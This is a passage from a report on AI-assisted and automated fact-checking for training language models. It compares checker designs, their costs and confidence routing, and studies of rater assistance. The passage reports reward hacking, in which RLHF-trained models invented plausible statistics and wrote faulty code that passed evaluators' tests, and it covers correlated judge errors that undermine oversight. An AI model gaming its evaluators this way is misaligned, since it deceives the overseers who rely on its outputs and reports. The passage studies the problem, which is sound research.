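| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
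|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more correct. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards.

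After training, the flaws in the arguments were harder to spot. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more plausible and its reasoning was more consistent. In one case it invented statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the students wrote.

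Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Those models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled the evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. When a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, researchers call it reward hacking, and an automated checker with blind spots could lead to it too.

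The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and much weaker than those of 2026. The evaluators also had short deadlines. Longer deadlines might not be enough, however, because the people whose verdicts were used for the first reading reward had no time limit.

The evaluators also didn't have to search for anything. A rater checking an obscure claim often can't find the source, and so has even less evidence to judge by besides the wording. A model trained on such ratings might learn to give a volume and page number for Garrow's 1908 moss list, which would make the false date more convincing to anyone without access to the journal.

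## How is AI critique supposed to extend checking to more prompts?

Rater hours are scarce, and computing time is cheap by comparison. If AI systems did part of the checking, a developer might get a usable check on far more responses, perhaps even ones like the Garrow biography. The argument for this has four premises:

1. An automated check costs far less than a human one.
2. It is accurate enough on the prompts it adds.
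3. The trained model doesn't share the checker's errors or learn to exploit them.
4. Checking more prompts makes the model more factual on those prompts.

Coverage rises if premises 1 and 2 are true. Premises 3 and 4 concern whether the extra coverage lasts through training and improves the model.

### What each premise needs

Premise 1 is the safest. Dentan and colleagues had two AI models label about 34,100 claims for roughly $50, or less than a fifth of a cent each. Niwa and colleagues paid $7.50 per claim for human verdicts. The AI price doesn't include searching for evidence, but a search would have to be very expensive to close that gap.

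The useful evidence for premise 2 comes from tests on obscure claims, scored against labels from people who know the subject. A checker's average accuracy on ordinary prompts is not much help, because a checker that can place Hexham in Northumberland but can't date the moss list mostly duplicates what raters can already do.

Premise 3 depends on how far the two models' mistakes overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, point out that people who use one model to audit another almost never test this. Suppose two models wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of all false claims. The share that both accept is

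$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1%. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' yes-or-no answers, both accept about 3.3%.

The team tested 15 open models on five sets of claims. Up to 37% of the claims that two models accepted were false, though this figure depends partly on how many false claims a test set contains. Pairing models from different families barely helped. When the team read the verdicts from the models' internal activations, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly.

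These models judged a fixed list of claims. Gorbett and colleagues note that the overlap may be larger when one model judges another's writing. A checker that searches the web, though, may find evidence that the first model never had. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a judge model that relies on its own answers passes wrong answers it would have given and fails right answers to questions it gets wrong. Training a model on those verdicts would teach it the judge's mistakes along with the judge's knowledge.

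Even if the errors don't overlap at first, reward hacking can make them overlap, as with Wen and colleagues' programming model. The checker would then be less accurate after training than it was before.

Testing premise 4 requires a training experiment that measures factuality with something other than the checker that supplied the reward. This is hard to do on a normal budget. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) relied heavily on automatic evaluators for both training and evaluation. The researchers did no human validation because of the cost, citing Min and colleagues' figure of $4 per response.

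### Who gives the verdict

Discussions of AI assistance often mix up three arrangements that affect coverage in different ways.

In assisted rating, which Jain and colleagues call "rater assistance", the rater sees a critique or some evidence but still judges every claim. This can save time and can make verdicts accurate enough to use on prompts where raters used to fail. But raters still have to spend time on every response, so the number of raters still limits coverage.

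A developer can instead replace the rater with an automated checker, so that rater hours no longer limit how many prompts get checked. Coverage could still shrink on any subjects that raters were good at checking and the automated checker is not.

Routing by confidence, which Jain and colleagues call "hybridization", uses the checker's verdict when its confidence is high and sends the other claims to people. To measure confidence, they ran their checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority. Routing helps only if confidence tracks accuracy and people do better than the checker on the claims they receive.

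Obscure claims could violate both conditions. If the only Winifred Garrow with an online birth record is the wrong one, all 50 runs may find that record and agree on the wrong year, so no rater will see the claim. The hawkweed claims might correctly go to human raters, but generalists would do no better with them than the checker.

### The arithmetic of rater hours

Let $H$ be the number of human hours available, $k$ the number of claims per response, $t$ the minutes per judgment and $r$ the number of raters per claim. People working alone can check

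$$N = \frac{60H}{k\,t\,r}$$

responses. With 1,000 hours, 12 claims per response, 3 minutes per judgment and 3 raters per claim, this comes to $60{,}000/108$, or about 556 responses.

If only a share $f$ of the claims goes to people, at $t'$ minutes each, the same hours can support

$$N' = \frac{60H}{f\,k\,t'\,r}$$

responses, which is $t/(f\,t')$ times as many. Assisted rating has $f = 1$, so it raises the number only if $t'$ is smaller than $t$. A critique that gives raters more to read and saves them no searching lowers it. The table shows some invented cases, all with the same 1,000 hours, 12 claims and 3 raters.

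| Arrangement | Share of claims sent to people | Minutes per judgment | Responses checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters alone | 100% | 3 | 556 |
| Critique that saves a minute | 100% | 2 | 833 |
| Critique that costs a minute | 100% | 4 | 417 |
| Routing, leftover claims no slower | 20% | 3 | 2,778 |
| Routing, leftover claims twice as slow | 20% | 6 | 1,389 |
| Routing, leftover claims five times as slow | 20% | 15 | 556 |

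The last two rows are included because a checker is likely to be least confident about the claims that take people longest to check. If $t'$ rises as fast as $f$ falls, routing gains nothing.

The Garrow biography comes close to this. By the earlier estimate, its eight obscure claims take an hour each and its four easy ones three minutes each, with one person per claim. Checking everything by hand takes 8.2 hours, so 1,000 hours cover 122 such biographies. If the checker settles only the easy claims, people still spend eight hours on the rest, and 1,000 hours cover 125. Routing can widen coverage much further on subjects like hers only if the checker correctly settles obscure claims by itself.

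$N$ and $N'$ count every response checked, even if the verdict isn't accurate enough to use, so neither formula measures coverage directly. A critique can therefore increase coverage even if it slows raters down. Suppose raters alone reach the required accuracy on 40% of their 556 responses, or about 222. If a critique adds a minute to each judgment but raises that share to 70%, they check only 417 responses and get usable verdicts on about 292.

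If a critique made one rater as reliable as three, the developer could also cut $r$ from 3 to 1. Even at four minutes per judgment, 1,000 hours would then cover 1,250 responses.

### Better judgments or more prompts?

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues had already suggested supplementing scarce evaluations of the true objective, such as human judgments, with frequent evaluations of an imperfect proxy, and learning when the proxy can be trusted. In one version, the learning system selects the attempts it would learn most from for human evaluation, which is similar to routing. Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments with simple control tasks and Atari games but didn't run any.

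OpenAI's researchers then developed assisted rating. In the WebGPT project, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained GPT-3 to browse the web and collect references, so that people could more easily judge the accuracy of its answers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques of summaries, and raters who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. That result supports the claim that critique improves judgments. The paper presents it as a proof of concept for supervising tasks that people find hard to evaluate, and mentions the effort and expertise needed to check facts about the world. But the raters in the experiment had the summarized texts in front of them.

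Saunders and colleagues state their key assumption, that judging the assistance is easier than judging the original answer. Checking when a journal published its first issue is probably easier than finding Garrow's moss list. A critique saying that botanists still recognise her hawkweed as a separate species gives a layperson less help, because judging it takes almost as much knowledge of botany as judging the claim.

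OpenAI's accompanying post, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), acknowledges that summaries aren't really difficult to evaluate and take people only about ten minutes each. The team hoped that people could eventually trust assistants with "all of the cognitive labor needed for evaluation". Raters would then have little left to do, so the plan starts with assisted rating, the only stage the experiment tested, and ends close to replacing raters.

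The claim that AI help widens the range of prompts also has two versions. Bowman's slides, titled *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describe the goal as answering factual questions that "no human could otherwise answer". This version is about harder questions, like those on hawkweeds. The other is about checking more answers. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris (2024) considers the more central use to be cases where people could judge any one AI action if they spent long enough on it, but don't have time to do this for every action. Oversight techniques are then meant to achieve the same quality with much less human time.

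Shlegeris also separates throughput (how many labels a budget buys) from latency (how late they arrive). Late labels make training less effective when the model is learning continuously from its own recent answers. Routing would still cause delays, because a response has to wait if any of its claims goes to a person. If a response makes twelve claims and each has an independent 20% chance of going to a person, only about 7% of responses ($0.8^{12}$) avoid the wait.

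Shlegeris's post offers an argument, not an experiment, and it contains a reason to doubt premise 4 as well. He writes that if larger models learn more from each example, the best strategy may be to buy far fewer labels and spend much more on each. A developer might then prefer one botanist's careful verdict on Garrow's hawkweed to a thousand automated verdicts.

None of these works measured how many more prompts could get a usable check. Research on fact-checking has mostly tested the other claim. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on Google DeepMind's project, Bridgers (2024) described the project's goals as more accurate ratings and the right amount of trust in the assistant. The study that followed measured accuracy on a fixed set of 1,918 sentences. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues said they knew of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as code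 and experiments, and of no documented case of a leading developer using scalable oversight protocols in production.

Developers and researchers often assume that the labels are good enough. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most systems that use one model to grade another either treat the grader's verdicts as true or apply rough corrections.

### Cheap labels of unknown quality

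The most serious objection to this argument is that producing more labels doesn't extend checking if their accuracy is unknown. A developer can run an AI checker on ten million responses overnight, but without knowing how often it is right, and on which subjects, nobody can tell how many of those responses were checked accurately enough for the labels to be useful.

The usual reply is that people can check a small random sample and use it to correct the rest. Statisticians call one such method prediction-powered inference, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies it to automatic evaluation. Let $\tilde{y}$ be 1 if the checker accepts a claim and $y$ be 1 if people find it true. With $M$ claims that only the checker judges and $n$ that people judge as well, the simplest estimate of the share of true claims is

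$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\tilde{y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j - \tilde{y}_j\right)$$

Suppose the checker accepts 84% of 100,000 claims. On another 500 claims, chosen at random, it accepts 85%, while people find 76% true. The checker's rate is 9 points too high on this sample, so subtracting 9 from 84 gives an estimate that 75% of the 100,000 claims are true. On average, this method gives the right answer even if the checker is badly biased, provided the human verdicts are correct.

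The human-labeled sample has to be random and fairly large, and automated labels may not reduce it by much. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the reduction depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the automated and true scores. With unlimited automated labels, the sample's effective size is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times its actual size, so a correlation of 0.7 roughly doubles it. They also prove that the effective size can at most double when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. A developer testing its newest model could easily be in that situation, although a checker that can search has an advantage.

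Sometimes AI judges save almost no human rating work. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared AI judges' ratings of occupational tasks with workers' own. The judges predicted individual ratings so poorly that they could narrow the uncertainty by at most about 4%.

Dorner and colleagues also show that reporting how often the checker agrees with people is not enough. If 80% of claims are true and the checker is right about 90% of all claims, its mistakes could all be false claims that it accepted, which would be half of the false claims.

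A checker can also do well on average but fail on obscure subjects, so a developer needs a separate sample for them. Estimating an error rate of around 10% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 384 claims. Getting one opinion on each claim would take 58 hours at Niwa and colleagues' pace of nine minutes per claim. At an hour per claim, it would take 384 hours, more than a third of the 1,000-hour budget. These opinions also have to be right. Huang and colleagues treat building a checker and building a reliable set of labels to test it as separate problems, and obscure claims make both hard.

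A developer can test the checker without reference labels by separately giving it two contradictory statements, such as that Garrow published her moss list before 1910 and that she did not. If the checker accepts both, it must be wrong about one. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs like this to find errors that two models shared, and the contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of those errors in the models' text answers. The test missed the rest because both models consistently chose the false statement.

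Spot checks are more useful for testing a model than for training it. If a developer estimates from a spot check that 9% of the checker's verdicts are wrong, they can correct an average score. But they still don't know which verdicts are wrong, so training still rewards the model for each false claim the checker accepts. The developer would also need to check a new sample after each round of training, because the model may by then be making more of the errors that the checker misses.

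## How does an automated fact-checker work, and what does it cost?

Most automated checkers follow much the same routine as a human fact-checker, except that language models split the response into claims and judge them, and a search tool finds the evidence.

FActScore, the scoring method that Min and colleagues developed for biographies, looks for evidence only in Wikipedia. SAFE, from Wei and colleagues' *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), searches Google instead. VeriScore, from Song, Kim and Iyyer's *VERISCORE* (2024), also searches Google but checks only claims that evidence could plausibly settle. DeepFact-Eval, which Huang and colleagues built for research reports, reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about them. Researchers still run the older designs on newer models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) runs SAFE on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and *Only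 Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore on GPT-5.

### Turning a response into claims

If the Garrow biography says "She taught at a girls' school in Hexham until 1911, and in 1908 she published a list of the county's mosses," a language model should split this into two claims, one about the school and one about the mosses.

Models often split text into claims too finely. In Song and colleagues' tests, SAFE's claims included "Longwood House is a place" and "3.2 is a number". Splitting too finely affects the score as well as the cost. Ten of the twelve claims about Garrow are true, or 83%. If the checker splits the false moss claim into three (she published a list, it covered the county's mosses, it appeared in 1908), only the last is false. The score rises to twelve of fourteen, or 86%, although the biography hasn't changed.

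Splitting can also change what a claim means. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by checking simple sentences whole. Their system checks the parts of a sentence separately only if the sentence links a long chain of people, places or things, or contains unconnected facts.

Next, each claim has to make sense by itself, just as it does for a human rater. FActScore skips this step and can leave a claim beginning with "His notable film credits" without saying whose they are. SAFE rewrites each claim separately. VeriScore shows the model up to three sentences before the one it is working on and one sentence after, so the model can fill in names as it writes the claims.

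Filling in names is riskier for someone as obscure as Garrow. If the previous sentence mentions her sister, the model may attribute the moss list to the sister. With a famous botanist, the model might catch the mistake because it has other information about who wrote what, but its only information about Garrow comes from the biography.

The checker then drops some claims. SAFE removes any that seem irrelevant to the user's question, but Song and colleagues found that this also removes claims worth checking. For example, the date when the Linnean Society elected its first women fellows is easy to check, but SAFE might drop it because it isn't about Garrow. VeriScore keeps claims that describe an event or a state of affairs in enough detail to identify it, without checking whether they are relevant, and ignores opinions, advice and fiction. It would keep the claim about the moss list but drop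 "She was a patient observer" as an opinion.

A dropped claim counts neither for nor against the response, so a false statement can go unchecked if its wording is vague enough. If the biography says that Garrow's hawkweed is the same as an earlier species but names neither plant, the checker may drop the claim, or keep it and search for something it can't identify. Song and colleagues' raters had this second problem with a claim about an unidentified "systematic review" of research on nicotine.

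### Searching and reading

FActScore combines the person's name with the claim and retrieves the five most relevant passages from a copy of Wikipedia (Lage and Ostermann, 2025, *OpenFActScore*). *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly said Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marked the claim as unsupported because Flaherty's Wikipedia page doesn't mention it, although the film's page does. Garrow has no Wikipedia page, so FActScore could confirm almost nothing about her.

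SAFE has a model write up to five search queries for each claim. VeriScore uses the claim itself as its only query and collects up to ten results. For the moss list, VeriScore would search for "Winifred Garrow published a list of the mosses of Northumberland in 1908" and probably get pages by other people about the county's mosses. A librarian would look for the naturalists' journal instead. SAFE could do this too if the model wrote a query for the journal, but Zhao and colleagues found that many of its searches returned the same results again.

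SAFE and VeriScore read only snippets, the few lines that a search engine shows with each link. Even if a scan of the journal is online, the snippet may not include the date of its first issue. Wang, Du and colleagues also tested a version of their checker that downloads the top five pages and picks out the most relevant passages.

DeepFact-Eval goes further. It handles one sentence at a time, after reading the whole report for context, and then works as follows:

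1. It writes up to five varied queries, to find documents on different aspects of the claim.
2. A smaller model summarises each document.
3. The checker writes follow-up questions for each document, to recover details that the summary left out.
4. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches once more. Otherwise it gives a verdict and its reasons.

For the moss list, DeepFact-Eval might find a history of the local naturalists' society and check when its journal began. If the journal began in 1910, the 1908 date must be wrong, even if the history never mentions Garrow. A checker that searches snippets for her name would miss this. But DeepFact-Eval also depends on such a history being online.

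### Reaching a verdict

In FActScore's final step, the software gives a model the five passages and the claim, followed by "True or False?", and records whichever of the two words appears first in the reply.

VeriScore sorts claims into those that search results support, those they contradict and those they leave undecided. Song and colleagues had people sort 320 claims the same way, using the search results VeriScore had collected. The results supported 176 claims and contradicted only nine. Another 128 had at least one part that the results neither supported nor contradicted, and the results conflicted on the remaining seven.

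Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged every label except "supported" into "unsupported". On these figures, the search didn't find enough evidence for 89% of the "unsupported" claims, and its results contradicted only 6%. For Garrow, the merged label would cover both the false date of the moss list and her true year of birth.

### Combining verdicts into a score

FActScore measures precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. If response $y$ makes $T(y)$ claims and the source of evidence supports $S(y)$ of them, its precision is

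$$P(y) = \frac{S(y)}{T(y)}$$

and a model's FActScore is the average of $P(y)$ over the prompts that it answers. Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind this. Nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. The second assumption means that Hexham's location counts as much as Garrow's main botanical discovery.

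Suppose a web checker confirms the four easy claims about Garrow and a third of the six obscure ones that are true. It has confirmed six of the biography's twelve claims, so it measures the biography's precision as 50%, although 83% of the claims are true.

Precision also doesn't measure what a response leaves out. Min and colleagues describe a short biography of Mary I of England that scores well but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A model can also raise its precision by writing less. Because the average excludes prompts that a model declines to answer, a model that answers only about famous people may look more factual than one that also answers prompts about lesser-known people such as Garrow.

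SAFE's F1@K score, which VeriScore also uses, tries to correct this by rewarding the number of supported claims as well. Let $K$ be the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. Then

$$R_K(y) = \min\left(\frac{S(y)}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K(y) = \frac{2\,P(y)\,R_K(y)}{P(y) + R_K(y)}$$

and the score is zero if no claim has support. $R_K$ stands for recall, although it only counts supported claims and doesn't test whether they are the important ones. With $K = 10$, three responses about Garrow would score as follows:

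| Response | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two easy claims | 2 | 2 | 100% | 20% | 33% |
| The full biography | 12 | 6 | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| The full biography and four facts about Hexham | 16 | 10 | 63% | 100% | 77% |

The full biography now scores higher than the two-claim answer, but including facts about the town raises its score further without adding anything new about Garrow. SAFE's relevance check should remove such padding, which is one reason to have it despite its mistakes.

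The score also depends on $K$, which Song and colleagues set to the median number of claims in models' responses to the same kind of prompt. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets it to 64 for two of its tests. With $K$ at 64, a biography of Garrow with ten claims, all true and all confirmed, would score 27%. There may not be 64 facts about her that anyone could confirm, so an honest model would lose points for writing about an obscure person.

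### Writing a critique as well as a verdict

A rater can't tell from a score of 50% which claims to doubt, or why. In *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a checker called FenCE to explain its verdicts. Given a claim and a document, it writes a critique and then labels the claim supported, contradictory or unverified. Because the critique comes first, the model can base its verdict on it.

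To make the training examples, the team started from public collections of claims that people had already labelled. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, wrote a critique and a verdict for each claim. The team kept only the examples where the verdict matched the human label, which was about 77% of them.

This filter can't catch a critique that reaches the right verdict for a wrong reason, so the team read 45 critiques and found 43 accurate. That is encouraging, but the sample is small.

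Xie and colleagues also wanted FenCE to handle evidence from different kinds of sources, so they collected more documents from a search engine, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts. For example, they found the actor Chadwick Boseman's date of birth in all three. They kept the new documents only if these led the larger model to the same verdict as the human label, because they assumed that a true claim will usually have more than one source. That assumption is weak for obscure subjects. If the only record of Garrow's birth is in an archive, the search finds nothing, the verdict becomes "unverified", and the documents don't enter the training set. FenCE therefore learned to use web evidence mainly from claims that the web could settle.

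For Garrow, some critiques could be much more useful than others. A critique that cites the date of the journal's first issue gives a rater something to check. The critique "None of the documents mentions a moss list" may be just as accurate, but the rater learns only that the search failed.

Xie and colleagues' system uses the same critiques to correct doubtful claims automatically. The model that wrote the response makes the corrections, but first it has to judge whether each claim is true without seeing any evidence. If its answer is "unknown", it has to delete the claim instead, because the team didn't want to train models on facts they had barely learned. A model whose answers accurately reflect what it has learned would probably delete most claims about Garrow's life, including true ones.

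### Estimating confidence

Jain and colleagues measure their checker's confidence by how many of 50 runs agree. In each run, the checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning, and rates each claim and then the whole sentence. A language model's output is partly random, so the checker may search for different things and reach different verdicts from one run to the next.

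If the fact-checker rates a sentence inaccurate in 36 of 48 usable runs, the verdict is "inaccurate" with 75% confidence. Jain and colleagues found these scores fairly well calibrated, so about 75% of the verdicts with 75% confidence should be correct.

Even 50 runs leave some noise. If the checker would give the same verdict 60% of the time in the long run, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 50}$, or about 7 percentage points. The measured confidence could easily be 50% or 70%, so whether a claim near the cut-off goes to a person depends partly on chance. More runs would reduce this noise, but not the errors that every run shares.

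A cheaper method is to have the model state its confidence. In *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a checker rates its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low before deciding whether to search. On one test, its final verdicts were right for 85% of the high-confidence claims, 67% of the medium ones and 80% of the low ones. Zheng and colleagues explain that low-confidence claims did better than medium ones because they often contained unusual names or technical terms, which made searches more precise. Medium-confidence claims looked familiar but could mislead. For example, a search on whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 finds pages about the 1921 prize, which he received in 1922.

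An unfamiliar name need not be a problem if good pages about it exist. But the checker assigns its label before it searches, so the label can't reflect whether those pages exist.

### Time and money

The designs differ greatly in price. Zhao and colleagues compared FActScore and SAFE with their own checker, BAFE, on biographies. Li and colleagues timed FActScore and VeriScore on 50 responses. The times below are for checkers that run their steps one at a time.

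| Study | Checker | Searches per response | Time per response | Cost per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | FActScore | Wikipedia only | 40 seconds | $0.02 |
| Zhao and colleagues | SAFE | 5 per claim | 29 minutes | $0.49 |
| Zhao and colleagues | BAFE | At most 1 per claim | 7 minutes | $0.07 |
| Li and colleagues | FActScore | 52 | 198 seconds | Not reported |
| Li and colleagues | VeriScore | 33 | 234 seconds | Not reported |

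Times can only be compared within a study, as the two results for FActScore show. SAFE's $0.49 is about an eighth of the $4 that Min and colleagues paid people to check one biography.

SAFE is slow because checking one claim can take 13 calls to a model or a search engine, by Zheng and colleagues' count. Two calls rewrite the claim and check its relevance, five write search queries, five run those searches, and one gives the verdict. The twelve claims about Garrow could therefore take 156 calls, 60 of them searches.

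BAFE was more than seven times cheaper than SAFE and four times faster because it checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. That shortcut works best for well-known people. Nearly every claim about Garrow herself would need a Google search as well.

Delays are easier to reduce than costs. Most checkers treat each claim separately, so a developer can run the checks in parallel. When Li and colleagues did this, FActScore and VeriScore each took about 11 seconds per response. The number of searches and the amount of text the models processed hardly changed, so the cost would have been about the same.

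Running fewer searches makes a checker cheaper. Zheng and colleagues counted an average of 107 searches per response for SAFE, 36 for FActScore and 19 for VeriScore. In the older designs, between 24% and 67% of the links a search returned had already turned up for the same response. Their own checker groups claims about the same person or thing, skips the search if it is confident about the whole group, and keeps notes on what it finds. It needed about three searches per response.

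Grouping creates a new risk in Garrow's case. If the first search finds a different woman with her name, the checker may use that page to judge every claim in the group. But comparing all the claims with one person's record could also expose a biography that mixes two people.

Reading whole documents costs much more. DeepFact-Eval, using GPT-4.1, read more than 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to check each sentence, which cost $1.16 on average. Checking related sentences in groups of five cut this to $0.30, and groups of ten to $0.21, with some loss of accuracy. If each of the twelve claims about Garrow were a separate sentence, checking the biography would cost about $14, or $2.50 in groups of ten. Raters would cost $90 at Niwa and colleagues' rates, and finding real answers to the obscure claims would cost about $540.

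Huang and colleagues' prices cover only the text the models processed and leave out search fees, which can be the larger part of the bill. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026) tests services that find people matching a description, and uses web searches to check whether the people they return fit. Checking four services' results for one query cost $0.86 on average, of which $0.75 went on searching and $0.11 on the model that judged the evidence.

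For the 66,000 responses in the earlier InstructGPT example, SAFE would cost about $33,000 and BAFE about $4,400. DeepFact-Eval would cost about $920,000 if it checked sentences one at a time, or $170,000 in groups of ten, compared with $5.9 million for raters. Repeated sampling could eliminate much of the saving. If each of 50 runs repeated all the work, BAFE would cost $3.35 per response, nearly as much as Min and colleagues' freelancers, and SAFE would cost about $25.

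Average prices probably understate the cost of checking obscure subjects. DeepFact-Eval stops early if it has enough evidence, and Zheng and colleagues' checker doesn't search at all when it is confident. Either would cost little to run on Hexham's location and much more on the moss list, where it might still find nothing.

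## Do critiques make human raters faster or more accurate?

Raters with AI help often make better judgments, but they seldom work faster, and some kinds of help make their judgments worse. The effect depends largely on how often the AI is right and on whether raters see a list of possible errors, evidence or a verdict.

### Finding more flaws

In the summary experiment by Saunders and colleagues, raters wrote down every flaw they could find in a summary. Some also saw eight critiques by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Most of the extra flaws these raters found were minor, and many were omissions. They found only modestly more factual errors than raters who saw no critiques.

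A rater who accepted every critique would also seem to find more flaws. To test for this, the team had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Raters found the flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The summary writers considered about the same share of the raters' objections valid in both cases (71% with critiques, 73% without). Raters took slightly longer with critiques because they had more flaws to write down.

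OpenAI later trained a critic called CriticGPT, mainly to find bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tested it with contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. When CriticGPT's comments were already on the form, the contractors produced much more thorough reviews than they did alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They mainly helped by deleting bad comments. The joint reviews contained fewer invented bugs and quibbles than CriticGPT's, but more than reviews by contractors alone.

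In one test that went beyond code, the team ran CriticGPT on responses from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless", and showed a second rater any critique that reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed that the problem substantially lowered the response's rating. Without a critique, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" responses. The comparison favours CriticGPT because the 24% covers only responses it had flagged. Still, a developer with few rater hours could use such flags to decide which responses to check again.

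McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would improve the training data, but did not test this because of the expense. They point out that a critic could also add its own consistent errors to the labels.

The code reviewers, like the summary raters, had the material they needed in front of them. A rater checking a fact also needs outside evidence, and AI can supply that evidence, a conclusion, or both.

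### Faster, but easier to mislead

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared these kinds of help. It used 200 claims, half of them false, from a game in which players write statements based on Wikipedia to fool each other. Eighty crowdworkers, split into five groups, judged 20 claims each.

People who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. Accuracy was 73% with ten relevant Wikipedia passages and 74% with a short ChatGPT explanation based on the same passages. People took 1.01 minutes per claim with the explanations, compared with 2.53 minutes with the passages.

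The raters worked faster with no apparent loss of accuracy, but their labels were less accurate than ChatGPT's own verdicts, which were right for 78% of the claims. A developer could have got better labels by copying those verdicts, without using raters.

The averages also hide what happened when ChatGPT was wrong:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
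|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

The drop from 49% to 35% is an example of over-reliance, in which people follow an AI assistant's wrong verdict and do worse than they would unaided. Raters spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones. Some said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Almost any rater asked about Winifred Garrow would be in the same position.

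Showing raters arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance, but made them less accurate on claims where ChatGPT's single explanation would have been right. When raters saw the passages along with the explanation, they took 2.7 minutes per claim and were not significantly more accurate than with the passages alone.

*On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* reports a similar effect. Crowdworkers who saw a model's labels and explanations tended to overestimate how truthful statements were, and wrong labels misled them. But they reported lower confidence in the mistakes they made by relying on the model, so a developer might be able to find some of those mistakes by asking raters how sure they are.

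Si and colleagues used a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and newer models make fewer mistakes. That would raise raters' average accuracy, but it wouldn't necessarily make them better at noticing the mistakes that remain.

### Google DeepMind's study

Jain and colleagues tested assisted rating and routing by confidence on the same 1,918 sentences, taken from Gemini's responses to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference label. The raters in the experiments were crowdworkers recruited through Prolific who had no such training.

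In the first wave, 475 crowdworkers judged the sentences without help. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict for each sentence raised this to 80.6%. This report uses the 80.6% figure, which comes from the paper's main text, although an appendix gives 84.7% for the same wave. The automated checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained to search for evidence, was right 87.7% of the time.

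People still did better than the checker on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the checker was right 60.5% of the time, while the crowdworkers' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using human verdicts for these sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts than the checker alone. The team chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences it used to measure the result, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

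In the second wave, ten separate groups of crowdworkers judged sentences on which the checker had low or moderate confidence. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the checker's output. The table gives individual accuracy for five of the groups on the 280 hardest sentences.

| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | When the checker was right | When the checker was wrong |
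|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
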